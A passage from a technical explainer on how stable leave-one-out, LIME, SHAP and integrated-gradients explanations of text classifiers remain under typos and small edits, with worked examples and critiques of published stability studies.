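The rule is more useful for posts that nobody has edited yet, since a tester who has calculated both sets of importances can just look at which word is on top. If editing moved importances by at most 0.1 in a large sample of similar posts, a new post whose top word leads by 0.3 will probably keep that top word when edited, though a sample can't guarantee it.

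Keeping the prediction stable does even less for the ranking than the bound suggests. Subtracting the importance of "bad" from that of "not" gives

f(x without "bad") − f(x without "not")

The score of the whole post has dropped out. The lead of "not" was 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 and became 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, and these figures would be the same if the exclamation marks had left the whole post at exactly 0.70. (If the tester ranks words by the size of their importance and ignores the sign, the whole post's score can matter, but the 2δ rule still holds.)

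The bound covers only words in both versions of the post. Deleting an added word or mark restores the original post, so its leave-one-out importance equals the shift it caused. Here "!!!" has an importance of 0.08, too low to rank first, but a hashtag that moved the model's score a lot could become the top word.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved a more general version in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Their result implies that no word's leave-one-out importance can change by more than twice the largest change in the model's output on any of the texts the method uses. The same limit applies to Shapley values, which the SHAP method below is based on. They describe their bounds as conservative because they depend on the model's worst behaviour on any input. Their proof compares inputs with the same number of features, so it doesn't directly cover a typo that splits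 one token into three.

### LIME

Deleting one word at a time can miss words that do the same job. In "great, great update", deleting either "great" may barely change the score because the other remains. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it four years before Ribeiro led the work on CheckList. For a text, it works as follows:

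1. Choose at random how many words to delete and which ones, and repeat this thousands of times.
2. Run the model on every shortened text.
3. Give each shortened text a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present. The coefficients of this model are the attributions.

The fitted coefficients c are the ones that minimise

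Σ π(z) · (f(z) − c · z′)²

where z is a shortened text, z′ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which words it still has, and π(z) is its weight. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of words in the explanation, so a word can disappear from it entirely after a small change in the scores.

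The random choice in step 1 adds variation that leave-one-out doesn't have. Two runs on the same post use different shortened texts and can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights in step 3. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and later measurements support this view.

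Many social-media posts are short enough to explain without random sampling. Removing words from a post with n different words can produce 2ⁿ versions, counting the full post and the empty one. For 12 different words that is 4,096 versions, fewer than the 5,000 samples LIME commonly draws, so a tester could run the model once on every version instead. For 20 different words it is more than a million.

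### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats a prediction as the joint work of the words and divides the credit among them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings. Imagine adding the words to an empty post one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival:

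φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

We can calculate this for the same example if we keep "tbh" in place throughout and assume that the model gives 0.50 to the post without "not" and "bad", with or without the exclamation marks. In the original post, "not" raises the score from 0.50 to 0.55 if it is added first, and from 0.20 to 0.70 if it is added when "bad" is already there. Its Shapley value is the average of those two increases, 0.05 and 0.50, which is 0.275.

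| Method and post | "not" | "bad" | Lead of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, original | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out, with "!!!" | 0.33 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, original | 0.275 | −0.075 | 0.35 |
| SHAP, with "!!!" | 0.115 | 0.165 | −0.05 |

In the original post, leave-one-out gives "bad" a positive importance because "not bad" is more positive than "not" alone. SHAP gives it a slightly negative importance because it also counts how much "bad" lowers the score on its own. Both methods still rank the two words in the same order, and the top word changes under both.

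In any Shapley calculation for a post of n words, the score of the whole post, f(x), contributes f(x)/n to every word's value. Because this amount is the same for every word, it doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking depends entirely on the scores of shortened texts, as it does for leave-one-out.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) explains that the Shapley value is the only additive score with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the word scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which is the score with no words present. In the table, the SHAP values add up to 0.20 before the edit and 0.28 after, so the post's overall shift of 0.08 must show up in the word scores. Missingness means that an absent word scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much in every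 combination, its score doesn't fall. Because consistency compares two models on the same post, it doesn't guarantee that scores will be stable between two versions of a post.

The formula requires the model's score for every combination of words, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted regression like LIME's, but with weights from the Shapley formula. It therefore shares LIME's weakness on longer posts. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP to compare the explanations of sentiment models and acknowledges that its stability score "inherits explainer noise".

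### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses gradients to measure a word's importance, rather than deleting words. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one of the numbers in a token's vector changes. Computing it requires access to the model's weights, so the method works for an encoder such as Cardiff NLP's but not for a commercial service that returns a label.

The gradient at the post itself can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their solution is to start from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, and add up the gradients along a straight line from there to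 the real input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero vectors as the baseline. Software takes between 20 and 300 steps along the line, then sums the results across each token's vector to get one score per token. The method uses no random sampling, so rerunning it on the same post gives the same scores.

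An edit can still affect the scores in two ways. One is through the baseline. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the model's output for the post minus its output for the baseline. If the post has a positive probability of 0.83 and the baseline has 0.33, the scores add up to 0.50, but if the baseline has 0.63, they add up to only 0.20. When an edit adds tokens to the post, the baseline also gets longer, and the model may give it a different probability.

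The other source of instability is the line from b to x, most of which passes through vectors that belong to no real word. The difference f(x) − f(b) fixes only the sum of the scores, so an edit that changes the gradients along the line can raise one token's score by 0.3 and lower another's by 0.3, even when f(x) and f(b) stay the same. Lin and colleagues point out that guaranteeing stability for methods that remove words requires only that the model's output change slowly, while gradient methods have a separate requirement, that the model's gradient change slowly.

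| Method | Model runs for a 20-word post | Same scores on a second run? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | yes |
| LIME | 5,000 at a common setting | no |
| SHAP, exact | 1,048,576 | yes |
| SHAP, estimated from a sample | set by the tester | no |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | yes |

The "yes" entries assume a model that returns the same score each time for the same text.

The methods can also disagree on an unedited input. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. A stability test therefore has to use the same method, baseline and settings before and after the edit, or it will also measure the difference between methods.

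### What takes the place of a missing word

Deleting words produces texts that nobody would write. Few texts like "not tbh" appear in a model's training data, so the model's scores for them may be erratic, and so may the explanations computed from those scores.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how deleting words affects the accuracy of a BERT classifier, which was 87.83 per cent on intact film-review sentences. Deleting one token, as leave-one-out does, lowered accuracy by 3.52 points, while deleting about half the words on average, as LIME does, lowered it by 16.38 points. These falls overstate the effect of unnatural wording, because deleting "not" or "awful" also removes real evidence about the label. Still, the difference between the two falls makes it likely that LIME relies much more than leave-one-out on texts that the model handles badly.

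One remedy is to replace a word instead of deleting it. The replacement can be a row of zeros, the "unknown" token, or a word that is likely in that position according to a language model. The last option, *input marginalisation*, averages the classifier's score over several likely words. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that it improves on plain deletion for single words. One reason they identified is that the likely words can include the original. In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives the hidden word "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the method mostly replaces "stepping" with itself. The score then hardly changes, and the word gets an importance near zero however much the classifier relies on it.

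Such a score could be very stable under edits because it would always be close to zero. The replacement words come from a second model, so a typo elsewhere in the post can also change the explanation by changing the words to which that model assigns high probability.

Pham and colleagues tested LIME's explanations by removing the highest-scored words from the training texts, retraining the classifier and measuring its accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly further when LIME had used BERT's replacements to choose the words, which suggests that the replacements helped it find more informative ones. However, they did not make its explanations agree better with the words that people had marked.

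### When the edit changes the list of words

All four methods score each item on a list, and an edit can change the list. If a typo turns "thanks" into "thakns", the edited explanation can't contain "thanks". Software that matches words by spelling will report that an important word has disappeared, even if the misspelled version has the same score. A tester should match words by position in the post and treat "thakns" as the same item.

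When a tokenizer splits "rathee" into "rat" and "hee", SHAP and integrated gradients may score each piece separately. The word could then stop ranking as the most important only because its score is split between two tokens. Adding the pieces' scores is a reasonable fix for these methods because the scores are shares of a total, although SHAP may give a slightly different value if it treats the word as one item from the start. For leave-one-out, the tester should delete the whole word, because deleting "rat" and "hee" separately produces two other misspellings, and their effects don't add up to the effect of removing the word.

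LIME normally treats all occurrences of a word as one item and deletes them together. If a post contains "good" twice, a typo in one creates a new item and leaves the old one with a single occurrence. An edit can also merge two items. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) gives the example of a tweet that already contained "thinking". The paper's software changed "think" to "thinking" elsewhere in the tweet, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first in importance. Part of that rise may have come from the merge, since LIME now deleted the changed word along with the original "thinking".

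Even an item with no influence on the model can affect LIME's weights, because an extra item changes how much each shortened text counts in the regression. With cosine distance, the usual measure for text, deleting one word out of three gives a distance of about 0.18, while deleting one out of four gives about 0.13. Programs also differ on whether they treat "!!!" as an item or as part of the background, so the tester should print the list of items before comparing scores.

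### Importance measured in probability

Probabilities distort a word's importance in the same way they distort the effect of an edit. Suppose a word contributes 1.0 to the margin of a two-label model, so deleting it lowers the margin by 1.0.

| Margin with the word | Margin without it | Probabilities | Importance in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.245 |
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.982 and 0.953 | 0.029 |

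The word contributes the same amount to the raw score in both cases, but its importance measured in probability is more than eight times as large near the decision boundary. If adding exclamation marks raises a post's margin from 0.5 to 4.0, the word will appear to lose most of its importance even though its contribution to the margin hasn't changed.

With two labels, this effect changes the size of leave-one-out importances but not their order. The word whose deletion lowers the margin most also lowers the probability most, so it ranks first on both scales. In the "not bad tbh" example, the margin importances of "not" and "bad" are 2.23 and 0.65 before the edit and 1.47 and 1.67 after it. The top word changes from "not" to "bad" in margin too, so the probability scale did not cause the change.

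SHAP and LIME are different because they combine results from texts with different margins. Suppose a post has three words, A, B and C, and the margin is 0 with only A, −1 with only B, 3 with A and C, and 5 with B and C. A's SHAP value minus B's is the average of the difference in margin without C (0 − (−1) = 1) and the difference with C (3 − 5 = −2), which is −0.5.

| Scale | A minus B, without C | A minus B, with C | Average |
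|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.00 | −2.00 | −0.50 |
| Probability | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

B ranks above A when the tester measures margins. The order reverses when the tester measures probabilities, because the large difference in favour of B falls where the curve is flat and almost disappears.

The original version of LIME explains probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting it to logits instead, which is more natural because logits, like a linear model's outputs, can take any value. It objects that the coefficients then describe changes in logits, which are further from the model's final decision than probabilities are. That objection is fair when the aim is to tell a user how close a decision was. Margins are better for comparing explanations before and after an edit, because a change in the model's confidence doesn't rescale them. Pham and colleagues measured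 their leave-one-out scores in log-odds, which for two labels is the margin multiplied by a constant.

With three labels, the tester also has to decide which margin to explain. The runner-up label may change from "neutral" to "negative" when a word is removed from the post. Choosing one pair of labels in advance, such as positive minus negative, ensures that the scores mean the same thing across all the shortened texts.

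### Is the classifier or the explanation method to blame?

When an explanation changes after a typo, either the classifier is using the words differently or the explanation method has added variation of its own. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experimental test that separated faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and side effects of altering the input. Two later studies of text classifiers tried to separate these causes and appear to reach opposite conclusions.

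Burger and colleagues kept the text and the classifier the same and changed only LIME's sample size. They explained predictions by BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples, and compared the results with those from the default of 5,000.

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias examples | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
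| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The explanations varied most for the long reviews, as expected if sampling caused the variation. Length doesn't fully explain the variation, since explanations for the shortest texts varied slightly more than those for the descriptions of symptoms. The averages also include the smallest samples, where LIME is noisiest. On film reviews, small changes in sample size had a large effect on the results below about 4,000 samples, but the results became more stable as the size increased.

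A larger sample did not remove the problem. For their main experiments, Burger and colleagues used 4,500 samples for each film review, yet repeated explanations of the same unedited reviews kept only 82 to 83 per cent of the five highest-ranked words. For the gender-bias examples, they used 1,500 samples, and repeated explanations kept 87 to 93 per cent of the top two words. They conclude that LIME is inherently unstable but do not determine what within LIME causes the instability.

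In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) attribute unstable explanations to the classifier. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on four datasets, including two of film reviews, and compared two kinds of random noise. The first altered the word vectors that the classifier receives, so it affected both the classifier and the explanation method. The second altered only the classifier's output probabilities, so any instability would have to come from the explanation method.

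Adding more noise to the word vectors moved the word rankings further from the originals, while adding more noise to the probabilities left the similarity of the rankings level and the overlap among the top five words unchanged. Tang and colleagues conclude that the classifier is more likely to be the main source of unstable explanations.

The second result may be weaker evidence than it seems. Their formula has a noise term for each label but none for each shortened text. If every shortened version of a post received the same noise, the formula would add one constant to all the scores and divide them all by another. This would multiply every LIME coefficient by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same however unstable LIME was. If each shortened text received its own noise, some change in the ranking would be hard to avoid. The mildest noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on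 probabilities that run from 0 to 1. With 200 samples, this would give a word's coefficient in a short text a standard error of roughly 0.07, enough to reorder words with similar scores.

They also calculated the condition number of LIME's regression, which limits how much a relative error in the model's scores can grow when the regression turns those scores into coefficients. In 500 simulations with 20-word texts, it was always between 5 and 7, and for texts of up to 40 words it was mostly below 13. Tang and colleagues cite 30 as the limit for a stable calculation. LIME is within that limit, but a condition number of 6 still allows a 1 per cent error in the scores to become an error of about 6 per cent in the coefficients. More importantly, the calculation takes one set of shortened texts as given, so it doesn't show what happens when LIME draws another set.

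The measurements are compatible, although the conclusions seem to conflict. Tang and colleagues asked whether LIME magnifies errors in the scores it receives, while Burger and colleagues asked whether it produces the same explanation when it draws different samples. Even if the regression doesn't magnify errors, the explanations can still vary because each run fits it to different texts.

Even when the text is unchanged, how much LIME's explanation varies depends partly on the classifier. If a classifier added up a fixed contribution from each word, LIME could recover those contributions from almost any large sample. Real classifiers also respond to combinations such as "not bad", which LIME's linear model can only approximate, and the approximation changes with the sample.

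The classifier can also cause instability by itself. Leave-one-out uses no random sampling, so in the "not bad tbh" example the top word changed only because the classifier scored the shortened posts differently. Neither LIME's randomness nor the classifier explains all the instability.

A tester can separate the two sources of instability for a particular model. Running LIME twice on the unedited post, with new samples each time, measures the variation from sampling. If the original and edited posts have the same number of words, deleting words at the same positions in both removes most of that variation from the comparison. For a post of up to about 12 words, running the model on every combination of kept and deleted words removes it completely. Any remaining change comes from the model's responses, the rule for replacing missing words, and any change to the list of items.

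## How stable explanations are when measured

An edit can change the top word of an explanation without changing the predicted label, as it did with the post "not bad tbh". How often this happens depends on the model, the edit and how the tester compares the two explanations. Within one 2026 study, the share of cases in which the top word changed ranged from 2 to 83 per cent.

### Five ways to compare two explanations

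A model labels the invented post "thanks the new app update is great" as positive. The label stays positive when one tester misspells "update" as "updaet" and when another misspells "thanks" as "thakns". The table gives each word's importance.

| Word | Original | Typo in "update" | Typo in "thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| thanks | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| new | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
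| update | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| app | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The first typo changes little except the ranking of two words with similar scores. The second leaves "great" ranked first, but "thanks" loses most of its importance and two words that carry no sentiment gain some. Common measures differ on which typo changed the explanation more.

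| Measure | Typo in "update" | Typo in "thanks" |
|---|---|---|
| Top word changed? | yes | no |
| Top-five overlap | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Spearman correlation of ranks | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The *top-word flip rate* is the share of posts whose highest-scored word changes. It suits a product that highlights one word, but it counts a swap between two words with nearly equal scores as a full flip and ignores changes among lower-ranked words.

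*Top-five overlap* compares the five highest-scored words before and after the edit. It is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either (the Jaccard index). After the typo in "thanks", the sets share three words out of seven, which gives 3/7 = 0.43. This is the lowest possible value for a seven-word post, because any two sets of five must share at least three words. The measure therefore makes explanations of short posts look more stable than they are.

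*Rank-biased overlap* compares the two top words, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, giving less weight to each longer list. If Aᵢ is the share of words that the two top-i lists have in common, and the lists stop at d words, then

RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + … + pᵈ⁻¹A_d) + pᵈA_d

The tester chooses p between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, the top word gets half the weight, so the typo in "update" looks worse. With p = 0.9, the top word gets only a tenth of the weight, and the order reverses. The last term gives identical lists a score of 1. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) includes this term in its formula for lists of known length. Without it, two identical five-word lists would score 0.41 at p = 0.9, so it is worth checking that the software includes it.

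*Correlation* can compare either the scores (Pearson) or the ranks (Spearman). The Spearman correlation falls to 0.11 after the typo in "thanks" because it weights rank changes among unimportant words as heavily as those among the most important words.

*Cosine similarity* multiplies the two scores of each word, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists of scores, treated as vectors:

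cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ² )

Pearson's correlation is cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each explanation's average score. The subtraction matters when most scores are positive. If three words score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 before an edit and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 after it, the correlation is −1 but the cosine similarity is still 0.71. Neither measure changes if every score in an explanation halves, so neither can show that the explanation has become weaker overall.

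A tester who reports the flip rate should also report the top word's typical lead over the second word and at least one measure that uses the scores. A high flip rate means much less when the typical lead is 0.04 than when it is 0.40.

### Matching each word with its edited version

In all these figures, "thakns" counts as the same word as "thanks". Requiring identical spelling would lower the top-five overlap from 0.43 to 0.25, because the two sets would share only two of their eight distinct words.

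Comparing words by position avoids mismatches caused by typos but creates a worse problem when words are added or deleted. In "so the update is great", the word "great" is fifth. Deleting "so" makes it fourth, and a program that compares positions records a change in the top-ranked word even though that word is still "great". Adding a user name at the start of a post would also shift every word.

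The error can be large. Suppose a program deletes k of a text's n words at random, and the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. Even if the explanation is perfectly stable, the top word keeps its position number only if it survives and every deleted word comes after it. The chance of that is

(1 − k/n) × 1/(k + 1)

For 4 deletions from a 40-word text, this is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the program would report a flip rate of 82 per cent. A program that tracked the words themselves would report 10 per cent, the share of texts in which the top word was deleted.

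The remedy is to record which new word each original word became. Added words have no counterpart in the original text, but they should stay in the ranking, because testers want to find cases where an irrelevant hashtag becomes the top word. Deleted words need separate treatment because the new explanation can't highlight them.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, show how much the matching rule can matter. They explained a DistilBERT model's predictions with LIME and replaced words with close alternatives, such as "puked" for "vomit". One of their two datasets contains tweets from research on gender bias, with an average length of 11 words. The table shows the share of tweets whose explanation they could push below a similarity of 0.5. In the right-hand column, replacements receive partial credit based on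 how close their meaning is to that of the original word.

| Measure | Identical words only | Partial credit for replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% |
| Spearman's footrule (how far words move in the ranking) | 83% | 2% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 28% | 14% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% |

LIME looks either very fragile or almost perfectly stable on these tweets, depending on the measure and the matching rule. The near-zero figures may overstate this stability, because the method that estimates similarity of meaning can give some credit to unrelated words. Typos don't raise this problem, since a misspelled word is still the same word and should get full credit.

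Burger and colleagues also tried a measure they call Kendall's tau. By this measure, between 95 and 100 per cent of the tweets were unstable at every threshold. They attribute this to the measure's sensitivity to LIME's explanations varying even when the text is unchanged. Their formula adds to the problem because it counts the ranks at which the two lists have different words. If the last of five words moves to first place, all five ranks change and the similarity is 0. The usual version of Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words whose order is reversed, which in this example is four of the ten pairs.

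### Seven kinds of noise on tweets and reviews

The closest evidence to everyday social-media use comes from Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and two small text-generating models (GPT-2 and OPT, with about 350 million parameters each). They tested the models on 1,659 tweets labelled positive or negative, 62 film-review sentences, and 1,142 posts from a hate-speech dataset. In all three sets, people had marked the words that mattered for the label.

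They added one kind of noise at a time. The examples come from a sentence that calls a film "artful" and "intelligent" and its genre "well-established".

| Noise | Example |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by a mask token, which stands for a hidden word | "artful" → mask |
| Word replaced by the unknown token | "artful" → unknown |
| Random character inserted | "intelligent" → "intDelligent" |
| Random character replaced | "well-established" → "Pell-established" |
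| Character replaced by one from a nearby key | "intelligent" → "intelligegt" |
| Leetspeak (digits and symbols for letters) | "artful" → "@r7ful" |
| Synonym | "intelligent" → "sound" |

The noise affected between 5 and 95 per cent of words. Marjanović and colleagues measured explanation stability at the 5 per cent level, as the average Pearson correlation between each text's word scores before and after the noise.

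Synonyms and typos from hitting nearby keys harmed accuracy and explanations the least. Mask tokens reduced accuracy the most, and leetspeak also had a large effect on most models' explanations. The weak points differed between models, with RoBERTa's explanations less stable when unknown tokens replaced words and ELECTRA's less stable when mask tokens did. These patterns were similar on tweets and film reviews, so they are less likely to depend on one dataset.

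The size of the edit explains part of the contrast. A nearby-key typo changes one character, whereas leetspeak rewrites most of a word and a mask token removes the word. An explanation ought to change when an important word disappears. The unknown token also occurs with real posts, because BERT's tokenizer produces it for any emoji outside its vocabulary. The synonyms did not always preserve meaning. In the example sentence, the software replaced "artful" with "disingenous", which turns praise into criticism.

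The 5 per cent setting also makes the explanations look more stable than they are. The software edited a text only if 5 per cent of its length came to at least one word, so texts of fewer than 20 words, including many tweets, stayed unedited and automatically scored a perfect correlation. This affects all the noise types in much the same way, so their ranking is more reliable than the measured level of stability.

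Marjanović and colleagues compared four gradient-based explanation methods. Integrated gradients was the most stable overall on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, while SmoothGrad was generally more stable on GPT-2 and OPT. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input vectors many times and averages the resulting attributions, which smooths out differences between the original and edited texts. Its explanations of GPT-2 and OPT stayed similar even when half the words were edited, but they agreed poorly with the words people marked, even on the original texts.

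The correlation between a word's attribution score and whether the word had been altered stayed below 0.3 in absolute value for every model and method, so the explanations did not simply switch to highlighting the altered words.

### Whether uncertainty reveals a poor explanation

Marjanović and colleagues tested whether a team could use a model's confidence to decide when to show users an explanation. They measured uncertainty in two ways. One is the entropy of the label probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. For the other, they ran the model several times with random parts switched off and measured the uncertainty across the runs. Using only texts that the model had classified correctly, they correlated uncertainty with plausibility, the agreement between the attributions and the words people marked. The table gives the range of correlations across all models,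 explanation methods and uncertainty measures.

| Texts | Before noise | Noisy versions included |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| Sentiment tweets | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Hate-speech posts | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

On the tweets, these correlations were weakly positive, so the explanations of less certain predictions agreed slightly better with people's choices. The correlations would be strongly negative if uncertainty revealed poor explanations. Hiding the explanations of uncertain predictions would have removed some of the more plausible ones.

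Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on noisy text become better at finding the important words when they are uncertain, but there may be a simpler explanation. Their plausibility score, mean average precision, tends to be higher when people have marked a larger share of a text's words, because even a random ranking then scores higher. If models are less certain about such texts, uncertainty and plausibility could correlate positively without any improvement in the explanations. The contrast with film reviews is also shaky, since a correlation based on 62 sentences has a standard error of about 0.13.

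Uncertainty didn't reliably indicate accuracy either. On film reviews, leetspeak sharply lowered BERT's accuracy but barely raised its uncertainty. On the hate-speech posts, leetspeak and unknown tokens lowered several models' uncertainty as well as their accuracy.

### Misspelling the most important word

A random typo usually falls on a word that hardly matters. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, tested a harsher case by misspelling the words with the highest attributions. They applied integrated gradients to a RoBERTa model that was fine-tuned on film-review sentences and was 94 per cent accurate. They altered an average of 1.8 words per sentence across 872 test sentences, changing "astounding" to "astoumding" in one that praised a film's acting and music.

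In about 770 of the 872 sentences (88 per cent), the cosine similarity between the two explanations fell below 0.6. Most values were around 0.4, compared with 0.77 for the typo in "thanks" in the invented post. The model changed its label for only 4.3 per cent of the sentences, so the misspellings would have appeared to do little in a test of the predictions alone.

Part of the shift could come from how the team combined tokens. In another test in the same study, they averaged the scores of a word's pieces instead of adding them. If they did so here, a word that split into three pieces would keep only a third of its score even if its total contribution stayed the same. But averaging is unlikely to explain most of the shift. If four words score 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the top score drops to 0.2, the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is still 0.88.

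This result is compatible with the finding that integrated gradients was the steadiest method on small encoders. Marjanović and colleagues compared it with other gradient methods under light noise, while Atmakuri and colleagues targeted the words the explanation depended on most. When Atmakuri and colleagues instead deleted the single word with the lowest attribution, the explanation changed substantially in only 7 per cent of the sentences. The choice of word matters for explanations as it does for accuracy, so researchers who report a stability figure need to state which words the edits affected.

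*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) reports that in tests on news articles and reviews, edits found by deliberate search can greatly change an explanation without changing the label.

### A score that compares different sentences

To compute their "Explanation Stability Score", Sakib and colleagues calculated SHAP values for film-review texts and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of different texts with the same label. They then replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms and calculated a new average among the reworded texts. They never compared a text with its own edited version, so despite its name, the score doesn't directly measure how stable a text's explanation is when the text is edited.

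| Model, on film-review test sentences | Originals | Reworded | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 14% |
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 10% |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0053 | 13% |

The cosine formula matches tokens by position, multiplying the first token's score in one text by the first token's score in the other, and so on. Suppose a model relies only on "great" in both "great update" and "so great", with scores of (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). The similarity is 0, although the model used the same word both times. If "great update" and "love it" both have scores of (0.8, 0), their similarity is 1, although the words are different. A low score such as BERT's 0.11 therefore doesn't show that its explanations are unstable.

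The fall in the score after rewording is slightly more informative, because the score would not have changed if every explanation had stayed the same. Sakib and colleagues report that BERT's fall is statistically significant (p = 0.021). But the size of the fall doesn't measure how much the explanations changed, because every explanation could change a great deal while the average similarity between texts stayed the same. Sampling also adds noise, since Sakib and colleagues estimated each set of SHAP values from only 100 model runs.

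They also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations withstood rewording better than those of the larger models. DistilBERT's score fell by only 0.0008, but it was already close to zero, and the relative drop was about the same as BERT's.

### Encoders compared with large language models

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models than the studies above. They compared two encoders with four LLMs from the Qwen and Llama families, using leave-one-out importance, which works on any model that returns label probabilities. For each model, they took 200 texts from each of three datasets and made 18 edited versions of every text, giving 64,800 cases. The edits were swapped letters, deleted letters, synonyms, deleted words, shuffled words, and translation into German and back. The table gives top-word flip rates.

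| Model | Parameters | Film-review sentences | News topics | Full film reviews | Average | Stable labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
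| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

On average, the encoders' top word changed in nearly half the cases, compared with about one in eight for the LLMs. These rates are similar when only cases with an unchanged label are counted, so changed predictions don't explain the gap. The top five words were steadier. The encoders' average overlap was about 0.61, which corresponds to nearly four shared words out of five. The LLMs' average overlap was 0.85 to 0.89, which corresponds to more than four and a half.

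Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs of this size give much more stable explanations. The gap is large, but several features of the study's design make it hard to attribute the gap to the models.

The published formula compares the top word's position before and after the edit, so deleting an earlier word counts as a flip even if the top word stays the same. Under word deletion, the encoders' flip rate was 83 per cent, close to the 82 per cent that a perfectly stable explanation would give in the 40-word example. The LLMs' rate was 20 per cent, which is too low for this formula unless their top words were usually near the start of the text. Perhaps the formula is a mistake and the software compared the words themselves. That would make the LLMs' rate plausible but leave the encoders' rate unexplained.

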